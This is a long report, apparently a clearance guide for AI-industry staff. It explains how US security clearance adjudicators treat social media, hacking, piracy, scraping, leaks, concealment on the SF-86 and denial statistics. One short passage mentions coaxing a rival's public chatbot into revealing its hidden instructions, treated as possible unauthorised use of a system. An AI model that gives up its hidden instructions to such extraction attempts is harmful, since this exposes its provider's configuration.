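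An investigator may start looking at an applicant's posts only after the applicant has signed the release form in the SF-86. The agency may not ask for passwords, make the applicant log in to a private account, send a friend request or use somebody else to get round privacy settings. It must make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm that a troubling post is about the applicant, and it may not act against anyone solely on unverified material. It normally may not look into the applicant's friends unless their posts raise a security concern or reveal a crime that the agency must report.

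The SF-86 does not ask for social media handles, according to *Social Media on the SF-86*, a guide on the careers site ClearedJobs.Net. However, the release that applicants sign covers both the first investigation and continuing checks, and it lasts as long as they keep their eligibility.

It is hard to tell how many agencies use these powers. According to ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016), the directive permits checks but does not require them. A 2018 directive extended the permission to continuous vetting, but ClearanceJobs' *Social Media Not a Part of DoD's Current Continuous Vetting Program* (2021) reported that the Defense Department had only run pilots. By late 2022 some agencies were checking social media, according to Nextgov's *Social Media Monitoring in the Security Clearance Process* (2022), though the government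 as a whole might not have been.

Social media screening came up again after Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord. An ODNI official explained that agencies can use social media checks, but "they implement it the way they want to implement it", according to Raw Story's *How the government's social media screening fails to flag extremists from within*. Teixeira had used private servers, which the checks do not reach. In *Reel Life vs Real Life*, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry association, asked the government for clear guidance on online behaviour. As of late 2026, the government does not appear to have published which agencies check social media or what they look for. An engineer should assume that an investigator may read a public account at any time, and that a colleague can report a screenshot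 of a private one.

### Hacking at sixteen and at forty

A teenager who gets into a school's network without permission meets Guideline M's first disqualifying condition, unauthorised entry, and may also fall under Guideline J, which covers criminal conduct. The SF-86's questions on computer misuse go back seven years, so a 30-year-old would not normally have to list a teenage intrusion, though an interviewer may still ask about it. In a 2007 case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a federal investigator testified that hacking had become a standard interview question and that people rarely volunteered information about it.

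The passage of time is the usual mitigating factor, and the applicant's age at the time of the conduct is one of the nine whole-person factors. In *ISCR Case No. 10-08384*, Rivera considered a man who had illegally downloaded files and got into other people's computers and a wireless network between 1997 and 2008. Rivera attributed the behaviour to immaturity and noted that the man had been candid in his interviews. Because that conduct lasted eleven years, an applicant whose hacking ended at school should have a much easier case.

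Adults who misuse administrator rights get less sympathy, even when the misuse is petty. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02486*, Borgstrom (2025) refused a clearance to a 48-year-old systems administrator who, at a previous job, had changed colleagues' passwords about six times when he felt insulted. The colleagues then had to come to him to get back in. Nobody reported him, he joked about it with his team, and the harm was some delay and inconvenience.

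The government learned of this only because he described it to an investigator, although he had answered "No" to the matching question on the form. The government raised concerns only under Guideline M, which was enough to decide the case against him. Borgstrom stressed that the man had been at least 38, had known the conduct was forbidden and had abused a position of trust. Neither of his two character references appeared to know about the conduct, so their praise did little to help him. He had also chosen to have the case decided without a hearing, so the judge could not assess him as a witness. An engineer at an AI company who cancels a rival team's training run out of irritation would be in much the same position.

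### Security research without permission

Guideline M has no exception for researchers who look for flaws in other people's systems, though they often see this as a public service. The first consideration is whether they had authorisation. If a company publishes terms inviting outsiders to test its systems, a researcher who keeps to those terms has permission. Going outside the terms, or testing the systems of a company that never issued an invitation, is unauthorised entry.

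Good intentions still count when an adjudicator weighs the case. ClearanceJobs' *Potentially Affected Persons* lists the factors as whether the person knowingly broke a rule, how often, how much harm they did or could have done, and how malicious they were. Someone who found a security flaw, took no data and told the owner the same day does well on harm and malice, but badly on whether they knowingly broke a rule. The listed mitigating conditions fit this person poorly. The condition on accidental misuse does not apply because the test was deliberate, and the condition on efficiency seems to have been written for employees who cut corners inside their own organisation. The passage of time does not help a researcher who did the test last month and plans to do it again.

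Testing a rival's public chatbot by getting it to reveal its hidden instructions, against the provider's terms, could count as unauthorised use of a system even if nobody broke in. An adjudicator would probably treat one evening of this as trivial and a sustained effort to extract a competitor's secrets as serious.

Guideline M is more lenient about accidents. If an engineer's automated agent accidentally accesses another company's server, the engineer can rely on the mitigating condition for unintentional conduct, but only if they act promptly to put it right and tell the appropriate people.

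### Pirated films, books and software

Piracy comes up particularly often at the National Security Agency and the military's cyber command, according to ClearanceJobs, probably because they recruit people who grew up doing it. The most detailed recent decision is Hale (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-00919*. The applicant, a 37-year-old with a doctorate, admitted to downloading films, television programmes, e-books and games worth an estimated $54,000. He argued that subscription services had reduced their value to $6,360 at current prices.

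The applicant had copied games for a party in about 2001, when he was a teenager, and had once visited an illegal marketplace on the dark web without buying anything. Hale found that time had resolved both concerns, but not the applicant's habit of illegal downloading, because his university had reprimanded him for it in 2005 and he had later resumed it. The applicant wrote that he had stopped after his clearance interview in July 2022, but also gave October 2022 as the date of his last illegal download. Hale refused the clearance and asked for a longer record of good behaviour. Six years of unfiled tax returns also counted against the applicant, so the case does not show that piracy alone would have led to a refusal.

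Other cases at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals show the scale of downloading and the details that judges record. In a 2018 case, a man had downloaded about 5,000 songs and 60 films over three years while working for a defence contractor. In 2017, a judge noted that an applicant had done most of his downloading at college, had never shared files on a peer-to-peer network and had copied no proprietary software. In a 2011 case, the applicant had stopped in 2008 and now bought his music and films from legal shops. An applicant with a similar past should be able to say when they stopped, and it helps a great deal if they did so before completing the SF-86.

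AI researchers can also face this problem over something they did for work, perhaps on instructions, such as downloading a library of pirated books to train a model. They might cite Guideline M's condition for misuse in the interest of organisational efficiency, but that condition also requires the misuse to be minor, which downloading a hundred thousand books is not. A written instruction from the company, given after its lawyers had reviewed the plan, would help more, since it bears on whether the researcher knowingly did wrong.

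### Scraping against a site's terms

No published decision of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) appears to deal with scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The nearest is a 2008 case involving a man who swapped files about once a month, taking games, films, antivirus programs and a serial number that would have cost him $29.99. The government alleged both unauthorised entry and unauthorised copying. According to ClearanceJobs, the judge found that the man had entered only systems open to the public, which left only the copying to decide.

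On that reasoning, a researcher who scrapes public pages has not made an unauthorised entry, whatever the site's terms say. They may still have made unauthorised use of a system, which is a separate condition. ODNI does not explain whether the "rules" in Guideline M include a website's terms. If they do, a very large share of internet users have broken Guideline M, so an adjudicator has good reason to look for more serious conduct. Creating fake accounts, getting past a login or continuing after the owner has blocked the scraper would be more serious, because each shows that the researcher knew the access was unwelcome. A scraper that overloads a site could also count as denying others access to it.

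### Taking code to a new employer

An engineer who leaves one AI company for another with a folder of training scripts can raise security concerns under three guidelines. Guideline K covers storing protected information in an unauthorised place, and Guideline M covers downloading proprietary data to an unauthorised system. Guideline E covers releasing proprietary information and breaking a written promise to an employer, such as the one in most confidentiality agreements. The case is much worse if the new employer uses the scripts.

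The government has brought cases under all three of these guidelines together. Loughran (2014), in *ISCR Case No. 14-02447*, refused a clearance on all three, as did Benson (2023), in *ISCR Case No. 21-00528*. But Ricciardello (2011), in *ISCR Case No. 09-03693*, found that an applicant had resolved the concerns under all three.

The best defence under Guideline K covers a violation that was inadvertent, promptly reported, not part of a pattern and without evidence that the information leaked. An engineer who finds, a month after leaving, that an old repository is still syncing to a personal laptop should tell the former employer in writing. Quietly deleting it would leave the engineer without proof that the syncing was accidental.

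Unclear instructions are another mitigating condition, and may matter more as work habits change. If a company forbids pasting its code into an outside chatbot, an engineer who does so has handled protected information on an unauthorised system. If the company had no policy, or a contradictory one, the engineer has a fair argument for mitigation. Doing it again after a manager's warning meets a separate disqualifying condition, which covers lax practices that persist despite counselling.

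SEAD 4 does not define proprietary information, but the term plainly covers source code and model weights. An employer cannot reasonably claim an engineer's general skill at training models, but might reasonably claim the exact settings of an unreleased model, even if the engineer carries them only in memory. Guideline K covers speech as well as files and specifically mentions disclosure to people at seminars, meetings and conferences, so an indiscreet conversation at an AI conference dinner could fall under it.

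### Talking to journalists

Guideline K lists the media among the unauthorised recipients of protected information. An AI company employee who tells a reporter that the company skipped a safety test may therefore meet the guideline's first disqualifying condition. The employee may also have broken a confidentiality agreement, which brings in Guideline E. Neither guideline lists the public interest as a mitigating condition, so the employee would have to rely on motivation, one of the nine whole-person factors, and could argue that the information was not protected. Reporting the same facts to a regulator legally authorised to receive them should be much safer.

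The Pentagon recently revoked the security clearance of Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, over an alleged leak to the press. On 7 August 2026 a spokesman announced the decision on social media, with immediate effect, and accused Kendall of disclosing classified information about Air Force One. Kendall had commented in two newspapers on the hurried conversion of a jet donated by Qatar. According to Military Times' *Pentagon revokes security clearance from Biden's Air Force secretary* (2026), one of the articles attributed two sentences to him, including a remark that there had not been time for all the normal modifications.

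Kendall denies revealing anything classified and suggests that the real reason may be his criticism of the administration. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, told the newspaper that the Pentagon had not specified which information it meant and had made no contact beyond the post (Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026)). Kendall plans to sue. Guideline K plainly applies if he did disclose classified capabilities, but without the particulars nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether he did.

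### Pseudonyms and explicit chats

Posting under a pseudonym meets no disqualifying condition by itself, and many AI researchers do it. The content matters, and so does the secrecy, because of Guideline E's concern about blackmail. An anonymous account about chess openings is harmless. One that mocks the owner's colleagues by name, or hints at unreleased work, gives a hostile reader something to threaten them with. The owner can reduce the risk by closing the account or by telling the people from whom they have been hiding it. (Buying drugs or getting to know foreign nationals through such an account raises the concerns covered earlier.)

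Guideline D covers sexual behaviour in electronic or written messages as well as in person. ODNI accepts "strictly private, consensual, and discreet" behaviour as a mitigating factor, so explicit messages between two adults on their own phones should not concern an adjudicator. Messages are more concerning if they are public or compulsive, or if the other person could use them as leverage.

Using an employer's equipment changes how online behaviour is assessed. In 2010 ClearanceJobs reported that most Guideline M cases at DOHA in the preceding few years had involved unauthorised use of a system, almost always involving pornography on a work computer. In *ISCR Case No. 11-09056*, Coacher (2014) found that the government had not established a concern under Guideline D (sexual behaviour) but still refused the clearance under Guidelines M and E. A software engineer in his mid-thirties, first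 cleared in about 2011, lost his case under all three guidelines in October 2025 because of a long-standing pornography addiction that treatment had only partly resolved. ClearanceJobs reported that the Appeal Board upheld the refusal.

The largest recent action of this kind concerned chatrooms on Intelink, the intelligence agencies' shared network. In February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered the agencies to identify staff who had taken part in explicit chats, dismiss them and revoke their clearances. She issued the order on a Tuesday and set a deadline of that Friday, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Spy Chief Fires Officials, Citing Explicit Transgender Chat* (2025). More than 100 people from 15 agencies were involved. ODNI (2025) said in a press release about a wider review of chatrooms that it would hold contractors as well as employees to account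 for breaking the platforms' terms of use.

Gabbard called the chats an "egregious violation of trust" on a platform meant for professional use (Blackburn, in *Tulsi Gabbard says more than 100 intelligence officers will be fired*). Sexual messages on a classified network are a fairly clear misuse under Guideline M. The difficulty is that participants also discussed polyamory, gender transition surgery and politics, NBC San Diego reported, and Bloomberg Government described exchanges about transgender experiences that were only sometimes explicit. Three days is very little time to work out who wrote what, let alone to weigh each person's whole record as SEAD 4 requires.

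### Political posts

Guideline A, the only one of the thirteen that deals directly with political commitments, focuses on violence and illegality. Calling for someone to bomb a data centre to force a change in government policy very probably meets at least one of its conditions, but saying that a president is a disgrace, or that the government should nationalise every AI company, meets none.

One condition is loosely worded. It covers sympathy with people who use "any other illegal or unconstitutional means" to influence the government. Read literally, this could include an engineer who posts in support of protesters arrested for blocking the entrance to a federal building. The mitigating conditions would cover someone who was briefly curious about the movement or studying it, but they were not written for someone who sincerely approves of peaceful civil disobedience. ODNI asks adjudicators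 to use common sense, and they would have to do so in this case.

Recent actions over political posts have mostly relied on other rules. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in September 2025, a Secret Service agent, Anthony Pough, wrote on Facebook that Kirk had "spewed hate and racism on his show" and alluded to karma. The agency put him on leave and revoked his clearance, according to CBS News' *U.S. Secret Service puts agent on leave who wrote negative Facebook post*. Its public statement cited its code of conduct and did not mention a guideline. The director, Sean Curran, told staff that political attacks were increasing and instructed them to work without political bias.

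That is a serious reason for discipline at an agency that protects politicians of both parties, but a weaker reason for revoking a clearance, because the post did not advocate violence or disclose anything. The agency might have relied on Guideline E, whose catch-all condition covers "inappropriate behavior", but only as part of an assessment of the whole person.

SAN's *Hundreds in DOD investigated for Charlie Kirk posts* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to search for posts that mocked or condoned Kirk's killing, and that nearly 300 department employees, including contractors, were investigated. *Military personnel suspended for social media posts tied to Charlie Kirk's death* (Flaherty, 2025) reports that several people were suspended within a week of the killing. These were employment measures, and the figure of nearly 300 is not a count of lost clearances. Such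 an investigation could still appear later in the clearance file of an AI engineer on a defence contract.

Complaints about political vetting also come from the right. Empower Oversight (2025), a group that represents whistleblowers, accused the FBI of using clearance reviews against Trump supporters and vaccine sceptics. It said investigators had asked one employee's co-workers improper political questions. The Justice Department agreed to cancel his suspension after more than three years, rehire him with back pay and restore his clearance.

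### Whether a court can step in

Some revocations have skipped the usual process. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced on X that 37 people had lost their clearances. One of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, wrote in *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) that he had received no warning, interview or specific allegation. He did not use social media and learned of the decision from a friend. His account is one-sided, but a public list is not the Statement of Reasons that an ordinary contractor receives.

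Zaid's own case is testing whether people in this position can sue. He had represented an intelligence whistleblower and, in February 2025, sued on behalf of FBI employees (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He lost his clearance the next month. In December, Judge Amir Ali barred the government from applying the revocation to him, finding that he would probably succeed on claims of retaliation for speech, denial of due process and interference with the right to counsel. Ali said the Constitution forbids retaliation even for speech critical of the government (Nonprofit Issues, *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*). The government could still revoke the clearance for independent reasons through its normal process (Cappelletti, 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*).

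The government appealed, relying on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that stopped a federal employment board from reviewing the merits of a clearance denial. The appeals court in Washington had already held in *Lee v. Garland* that *Egan* also bars constitutional challenges to adverse clearance decisions, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. At a hearing in May 2026, a government lawyer argued that courts could not intervene even if a president revoked a clearance because of the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

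According to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, replied that in the earlier cases an agency had at least begun to assess the person, whereas here the president had decided first, with no investigation, interview or notice. The distinction is sensible because a court can ask whether anybody made a security judgement without asking whether the judgement was right. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

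An AI company employee whose posts lead to an ordinary Statement of Reasons can still go before a DOHA judge and argue that no guideline covers the posts. If the government wins the appeal, an employee who loses a clearance by presidential order, with no Statement of Reasons, may have nowhere to make that argument.

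## Leaving things out of the form

An applicant who hides a fact gives the adjudicator a second problem to weigh. The fact may be minor or old, but the concealment is recent, and it misleads the people deciding whether to trust the applicant. In several DOHA cases, a judge excused an applicant's drug use but denied the clearance because of the false answer about it.

### Mistakes, lies and refusals

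ODNI's Guideline E, on personal conduct, is strictest about refusing to cooperate. Applicants who, without reasonable cause, refuse to meet the investigator, complete the forms, sign the releases or take a required polygraph will "normally" be turned down or have their processing cancelled. The same applies to anyone who refuses to give "full, frank, and truthful answers" to lawful questions. An engineer who refuses to tell an investigator a former partner's nationality because it is private may therefore create a worse problem than the answer would have.

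Lying is on the ordinary list of conditions that may disqualify a person. The main condition is "deliberate omission, concealment, or falsification of relevant facts" on a security questionnaire. A related condition covers misleading an employer, an investigator, a security official or a doctor involved in the case. Someone who forgets a trip or honestly misreads a question does not meet the main condition, because the omission must be deliberate. Judges have to infer intent from evidence such as how clear the question was, how recent the event was, and whether the applicant's explanation has changed.

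The most useful mitigating condition is a prompt, good-faith correction made "before being confronted with the facts". Another covers omissions made on bad advice, but only if the advice came from a lawyer or someone whose job includes advising on security processes, and the applicant cooperates fully once told of the duty to answer. The guideline's conditions on minor or old conduct and on blackmail also apply.

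### A polygraph, marijuana and a girlfriend

In *ISCR Case No. 25-00900*, Hogan (2026) considered a 30-year-old contractor employee with several computer certifications who had held a clearance since his time in the Air Force. In early 2023 his grandfather had a heart attack and he was in a minor car accident. He began using a marijuana vape pen two or three times a week, alone in his flat. He bought the marijuana legally under state law but knew clearance holders could not use it.

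On 22 February 2023 he took a polygraph for a new contract and did not mention his marijuana use, which continued until April. On 2 May, in the interview before a second polygraph, he admitted the use and said he had hidden it because he feared losing his clearance. About three weeks later the agency removed his access to Sensitive Compartmented Information.

The government also accused him of concealing a relationship with a Philippine citizen, a teacher in the United States on a work visa. They were together from May to December 2022, and police arrested her during one of their video calls. He had left her off an earlier form out of embarrassment, and left off other foreign contacts because he was "too lazy" to list them. After the second polygraph he reported her through his employer and listed her on his July 2023 application.

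Hogan decided both accusations of concealment in the clearance holder's favour. The man had deliberately hidden his marijuana use, but he volunteered it before the second polygraph began, which also reduced the risk of blackmail. Leaving out the girlfriend was not "a material omission", since the relationship had ended and nothing showed that the polygrapher had asked about foreign contacts. He still lost the clearance in March 2026, almost three years after he last used marijuana, because he had used it while cleared, knowing the rule, and had continued after the first polygraph.

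The ruling on concealment was fairly generous. He waited ten weeks to correct the record, and he believed he had failed the first polygraph, so a stricter judge might have said that the second one had already put him on notice. (A polygraph result alone could not have cost him the clearance, because ODNI forbids adverse action based solely on the examiner's technical reading. His own admission could.)

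### An omission that the judge excused

Two months later the same judge cleared a man whose false answers seemed more serious. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00528* (Hogan, 2026), the applicant was 26, had been to trade school and was applying for the first time. He had eaten two marijuana edibles in his life, one on a school trip in about 2018 and one in February 2024 for a sprained ankle. Shortly after the second he failed a drug test at work, and his employer put him on leave for two weeks.

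The next month he answered "No" on the clearance form to the questions about drug use and workplace discipline. He did not mention the failed test at his July interview, but he admitted everything when the investigator brought it up. He first said he had misread the drug question, and later said he had thought marijuana was legal where he lived.

Hogan accepted that an inexperienced employee might not realise that two weeks of leave was a suspension. She found the drug omission deliberate, since he had filled in the form only about a month after the failed test. She excused it because it was his first application, he had not understood how much accuracy mattered, and he had told the full story once asked. The reasoning is a little hard to follow, because she also found that he had not known marijuana was illegal under federal law, which would make his "No" look more like a mistake than a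 lie.

### Hidden facts that would have been excused

Three other applicants in the summer of 2026 overcame the concern about their drug use and lost because they had hidden it.

The case most like that of an AI company employee involves a 23-year-old software engineer. On his September 2024 form, he disclosed that he had taken LSD once, in 2022, and had been arrested that night. He added, "I have never used drugs after this." A friend told the investigator that he had used marijuana at a party in June 2024. According to the police report, he had also admitted taking marijuana and methamphetamine on the night of the arrest. He said he did not remember using marijuana at the party and that the only stimulant he had taken in 2022 was his prescribed Adderall.

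He had also broken two computer rules as an intern in 2021. He connected unauthorised hardware to his work laptop, and he took the laptop out of the office on a trip to McDonald's, then went back and told a mentor. He answered "No" to the form's question about unauthorised hardware because, he said, the question made him think of hacking.

In *ISCR Case No. 25-00531*, Harvey (2026) excused the applicant's drug involvement and computer breaches but not his answers about them. The judge found that an intelligent person with computer experience, who had discussed the breaches with his managers at the time, could easily understand the question. That seems harsh for breaches involving a cable and a lunch trip three years earlier, but the drug answers would probably have led to a denial anyway.

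*ISCR Case No. 24-01248* (Lafaye, 2026) concerned a 29-year-old test engineer who had held a clearance since January 2023 and ate a marijuana gummy that July, the month his state legalised it. He left the gummy off his next form and told an investigator that he had last used marijuana in 2022. He admitted the later use only after his girlfriend had mentioned it to the investigator. He then claimed not to have known that state and federal law differed, but he had acknowledged in a December 2022 interview that marijuana was still illegal federally. Lafaye accepted that three years without marijuana had resolved the drug concern, so on this reasoning he would have been cleared if he had listed the gummy.

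In *ISCR Case No. 25-00906* (2026), the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board reviewed the refusal of a clearance to a man who had used marijuana until the month before he signed the form. He told an investigator that he had answered "No" because he feared losing a job offer, and later argued that state law had made his use legal. He said that the form had nowhere to explain this and he had not wanted to contact security staff he did not know. He also argued that the circumstances were unique. The Board replied that "lying to protect oneself is hardly a unique circumstance" and upheld the refusal.

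| Decision | How the hidden facts came out | Drug use | Concealment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogan, March 2026 | He volunteered them before a second polygraph | Not excused | Excused | Refused |
| Hogan, May 2026 | The investigator raised the failed drug test | Excused | Excused | Granted |
| Appeal Board, June 2026 | He admitted them at interview, four months after the form | Excused | Not excused | Refusal upheld |
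| Harvey, June 2026 | A friend and a police report | Excused | Not excused | Refused |
| Lafaye, July 2026 | His girlfriend told the investigator | Excused | Not excused | Refused |

Older cases follow the same pattern. Matchinski (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 15-03222*, excused a woman's single use of marijuana while she held a clearance but refused her a clearance because she denied the use on her form. Murphy (2019), in *ISCR Case No. 18-02181*, reached much the same decision about a man whose use was infrequent and several years in the past.

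In the three cases where concealment decided the outcome, the judge had specific evidence against the applicant's excuse: the engineer's talk with his managers, the test engineer's 2022 interview, and the job-seeker's own admission of fear. The 26-year-old had also changed his story, but nothing in the record showed that he had known federal law. An applicant who claims to have misunderstood can expect the judge to compare that claim with everything they have told the government before.

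### The 2017 letter on interim clearances

People who argue that hiding a problem is worse than having one often cite an October 2017 letter in which the director of the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, answered questions from Congress about contractor staff with interim clearances.

By then DOHA had denied final clearances that year to 486 contractor employees who had received an interim decision, favourable or not, between 2014 and 2016. The service had granted interim clearances to 165 of them. According to the director, 151 of the 165 got theirs only because they had failed to disclose relevant information and the first checks had missed it.

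That is 92 percent, but the figure was almost bound to be high because of how the group was selected. The service grants an interim clearance when the form and the first checks look clean. Someone who declared a serious problem would usually have been refused one, and would be among the other 321. So the people who received an interim clearance and were later denied were bound to be mostly those whose problems were not visible at the start.

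The figures also do not establish that DOHA denied the 151 for concealment. Jones points out in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that the non-disclosure explains why they received an interim clearance, while the underlying problem could explain the denial. The letter's numbers support this, since only 102 of the 486 denials cited personal conduct, the guideline that covers false answers. Even if all 102 were among the 151, at least 49 people with undisclosed problems were denied on other grounds alone. "Failed to disclose" also does not necessarily mean lied, since some people may not have known about the problem, such as an old debt that a collector had bought.

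According to the letter, the service also withdrew 143 interim clearances during the investigations. The director attributed most of these withdrawals to falsified applications "and/or" damaging information found later, so the two causes cannot be separated. The Hill's *DOD report* wrongly described the 165 as contractors whose clearances the government had revoked in 2017. They were applicants who had been refused a final clearance.

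The figures cannot be turned into a rate either. The letter mentions about 200,000 interim decisions, but those cover three years, and many of the applicants were still waiting for a final decision because of a backlog of more than 700,000 investigations. The letter is better evidence that the first checks depend heavily on what applicants declare. One man held an interim Secret clearance although he had been found guilty of a misdemeanour, reduced from a felony charge of raping a child. The FBI checks missed the conviction, and a local police check found it only during the full investigation.

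Showing that concealment itself raises the risk of denial would require comparing people who hid a fact with people who declared the same one. Jones found no published data comparing these groups, so the case for candour rests mainly on Guideline E's wording and on decisions like those in the table.

### Why technology applicants leave things out

The form asks whether the applicant has "illegally used" drugs, and three of the five applicants in the table said they had taken that to exclude marijuana that was legal in their state. Walsh and colleagues list this among the common misunderstandings. Applicants must report the use even if state law allowed it, and the form has room for an explanation. Claiming to have misunderstood the question is likely to work less well for AI staff, especially those with doctorates, than it did for the 26-year-old from trade school. ClearanceJobs warns that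 mature, highly educated people find it harder to persuade an adjudicator that they misunderstood a question.

Foreign contacts are easier to forget by honest mistake. Someone who has worked in three countries may not remember a former flatmate in Zurich until a week after signing the form. Telling the company's security office that day would probably resolve the issue, because the omission was not deliberate and the applicant corrected it before anyone asked. If the applicant waits to see whether the investigator brings it up, the omission becomes deliberate. Few adjudicators, however, would believe that an applicant had forgotten a recent partner.

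Friends and coworkers also give bad advice. Walsh and colleagues say that applicants should ignore anyone who tells them to omit required information, hide foreign contacts, avoid mental health treatment or destroy documents. Applicants who have already followed such advice should correct the form through their security officer, explain at the interview, and record who advised them and when. The record may help show good faith, but the mitigating condition for bad advice would not cover advice from a coworker who got a clearance ten years ago, because that coworker is not a security professional.

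Some applicants also read the questions as covering only what seems important, as the software engineer did with his cable. Walsh and colleagues tell people to answer every question as written, even if the matter seems minor or unrelated to the job.

A fact sheet is less useful for people who leave things out because they are afraid. Walsh and colleagues say that hiding drug use can raise more serious concerns than the use itself. That is more reassuring to someone who used marijuana at university than to someone who used it while holding a clearance. The man who confessed before his second polygraph lost his access within weeks and his clearance three years later. Published decisions cannot show how often such people stay silent and are never caught, because a judge sees a lie only after it has been discovered.

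Leaving something out of the form is still risky, because investigators interview partners and friends, who may see no reason to hide what they know. An applicant who lies must also repeat the lie at every later interview and on every updated questionnaire.

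## What the published denial figures show

The US government publishes no clean, current figure for how often it refuses clearances. Calculating one would require knowing how many first-time applicants adjudicators decided on in a given year and how many of those they refused. Agencies have released parts of this data for different years and different groups of people, often with revocations mixed in. These partial figures suggest that the Defense Department decides against about 1 to 2 percent of the contractor employees whose cases it finishes. Several intelligence agencies have reported refusing about 5 to 8.5 percent of applicants. An engineer at an AI company could come under either system, depending on which agency sponsors the work.

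### Intelligence agencies from 2015 to 2017

Congress used to require an annual report that included denial rates at the intelligence agencies. ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* was the last edition to name the agencies. ODNI asked fifteen parts of the intelligence community for data. Seven supplied it, and the rest replied that they would have had to collect it by hand.

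| Agency, fiscal 2015 | Denials | Revocations |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| National Security Agency | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The denials come from first-time cases and the revocations from reinvestigations of people who already had a clearance. ODNI did not give the number of cases for any of the seven percentages, so they cannot be combined into one rate.

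ODNI attributed the differences to the order in which agencies screen people. The FBI and the State Department could reject a job applicant as unsuitable before the case reached a clearance adjudicator. Their human resources offices cancelled such cases, so they were not counted as denials. Other agencies weighed everything in the clearance process, where rejecting the same applicant would have counted as a denial. The FBI may well have turned away a large share of its applicants while reporting a denial rate of 0.1 percent.

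Screening people before adjudication may not explain the DIA's 0.0 percent, since ODNI did not name the DIA as an agency that does this. But ODNI noted that some Defense intelligence agencies adjudicated only contractors who already had a Top Secret clearance and needed access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. People who have passed one adjudication should fail the next less often, which may account for part of the DIA's figure.

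ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2016 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* covered ten agencies, identified only by number. Denial rates ran from 0.0 to 6.6 percent, with four agencies at 0.0. The tables appear to contain at least one mistake. ODNI wrote that Agency #2 had only two initial Top Secret cases that year, both still pending, but listed its denial rate as 6.1 percent. The description fits Agency #1 much better, which had two cases more than a year old and no denials.

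ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* lists rates from 0.0 to 5.9 percent for ten unnamed agencies. The agency numbers probably do not refer to the same agencies in 2016 and 2017, because Agency #7's rate fell from 6.6 percent to 0.2 percent. ODNI also stated that revocations had risen by 0.6 percent since 2016, but did not show its calculation. The simple average of the ten revocation rates fell slightly, although an average weighted by agency size could have risen.

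Fiscal 2017 was the last year with usable figures. According to Jones, ODNI dropped the section for fiscal 2018 and blanked out every value for fiscal 2019. Since December 2019 the law has required ODNI to count unfavourable decisions alongside favourable ones, but ODNI only has to send the report to four congressional committees. Jones found no public edition after April 2020.

### Defense Department totals

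About 5 million of the 5.4 million people in the national security workforce in October 2022 were Defense Department personnel or contractors. The department's figures therefore matter most, but they are mainly counts, without a suitable total for calculating denial rates.

Sean Bigley, then a clearance lawyer, obtained yearly totals through a freedom of information request and published them in ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021). The Defense Department denied or revoked an average of about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2019. Contractors and the Army had the most, but they were also the largest groups. The yearly average is a little under 1 percent of the 597,423 approvals, including renewals, that ODNI counted across the whole government in fiscal 2017. The department's own rate would be slightly higher, since some of those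 approvals came from other departments.

In fiscal 2020 the total fell by a third, to 3,793. Bigley attributed the drop to the pandemic making security staff less productive. This can only be part of the explanation, because DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021) reports that adjudicators finished clearing a backlog that had stood at 202,000 cases in early 2019. A denial involves letters, replies and sometimes a hearing, so the pandemic may have delayed denials while simple approvals went ahead.

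DCSA's caseload is a poor denominator for a denial rate because it includes more than clearance investigations. DCSA reported that its adjudicators closed 1,025,005 cases that year. About 614,000 were initial investigations at the levels used for Secret and Top Secret work, and another 171,000 were reinvestigations. Most of the remaining 240,000 or so were requests from security offices, incident reports, automated alerts and basic checks for jobs and building passes. The 3,793 denials and revocations were 0.37 percent of the whole caseload and 0.48 percent of the investigations alone, though some of them must have started with an alert or a report.

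Jones notes that DCSA reported 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases for fiscal 2021, or 0.22 percent. This rate has the same problem with the denominator. DCSA also reported about 16,380 preliminary letters warning people that it intended to deny or revoke their clearances, and about 1,744 final letters. It did not explain either figure, and some of the cases were probably still open or had closed because the person left the job, so the difference does not show that nine in ten people successfully contested the preliminary letters.

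### The 2021 contractor slide

The 1,810 figure conflicts with a slide on contractor cases that DCSA (2021) prepared for the committee that advises the government on contractor security. The slide is dated 5 October 2021, five days after the fiscal year ended. One of its charts sorts denials and revocations by kind of case, and its five counts add up to 2,529. Contractors are only part of the Defense Department's workforce, so their total should not exceed the department's.

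The slide's figures are also inconsistent with each other. Another chart divides 180,800 contractor adjudications by outcome. About 149,300 were favourable. The other four slices are 25,500, 4,100, 1,900 and zero, and they cover denial or revocation, loss of jurisdiction, no action and no determination. None is close to 2,529. Even if the denial slice is 1,900, it is larger than the 1,810 for all of Defense.

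The difference more likely comes from what DCSA counted than from the period covered. The slide gives no period, but DCSA was closing 12,000 to 14,000 contractor cases a month, so 180,800 is roughly a year's work. DCSA may have left denials by DOHA's judges out of its annual report but included them on the slide. The slide may also include denials that DCSA had proposed but that were not yet final.

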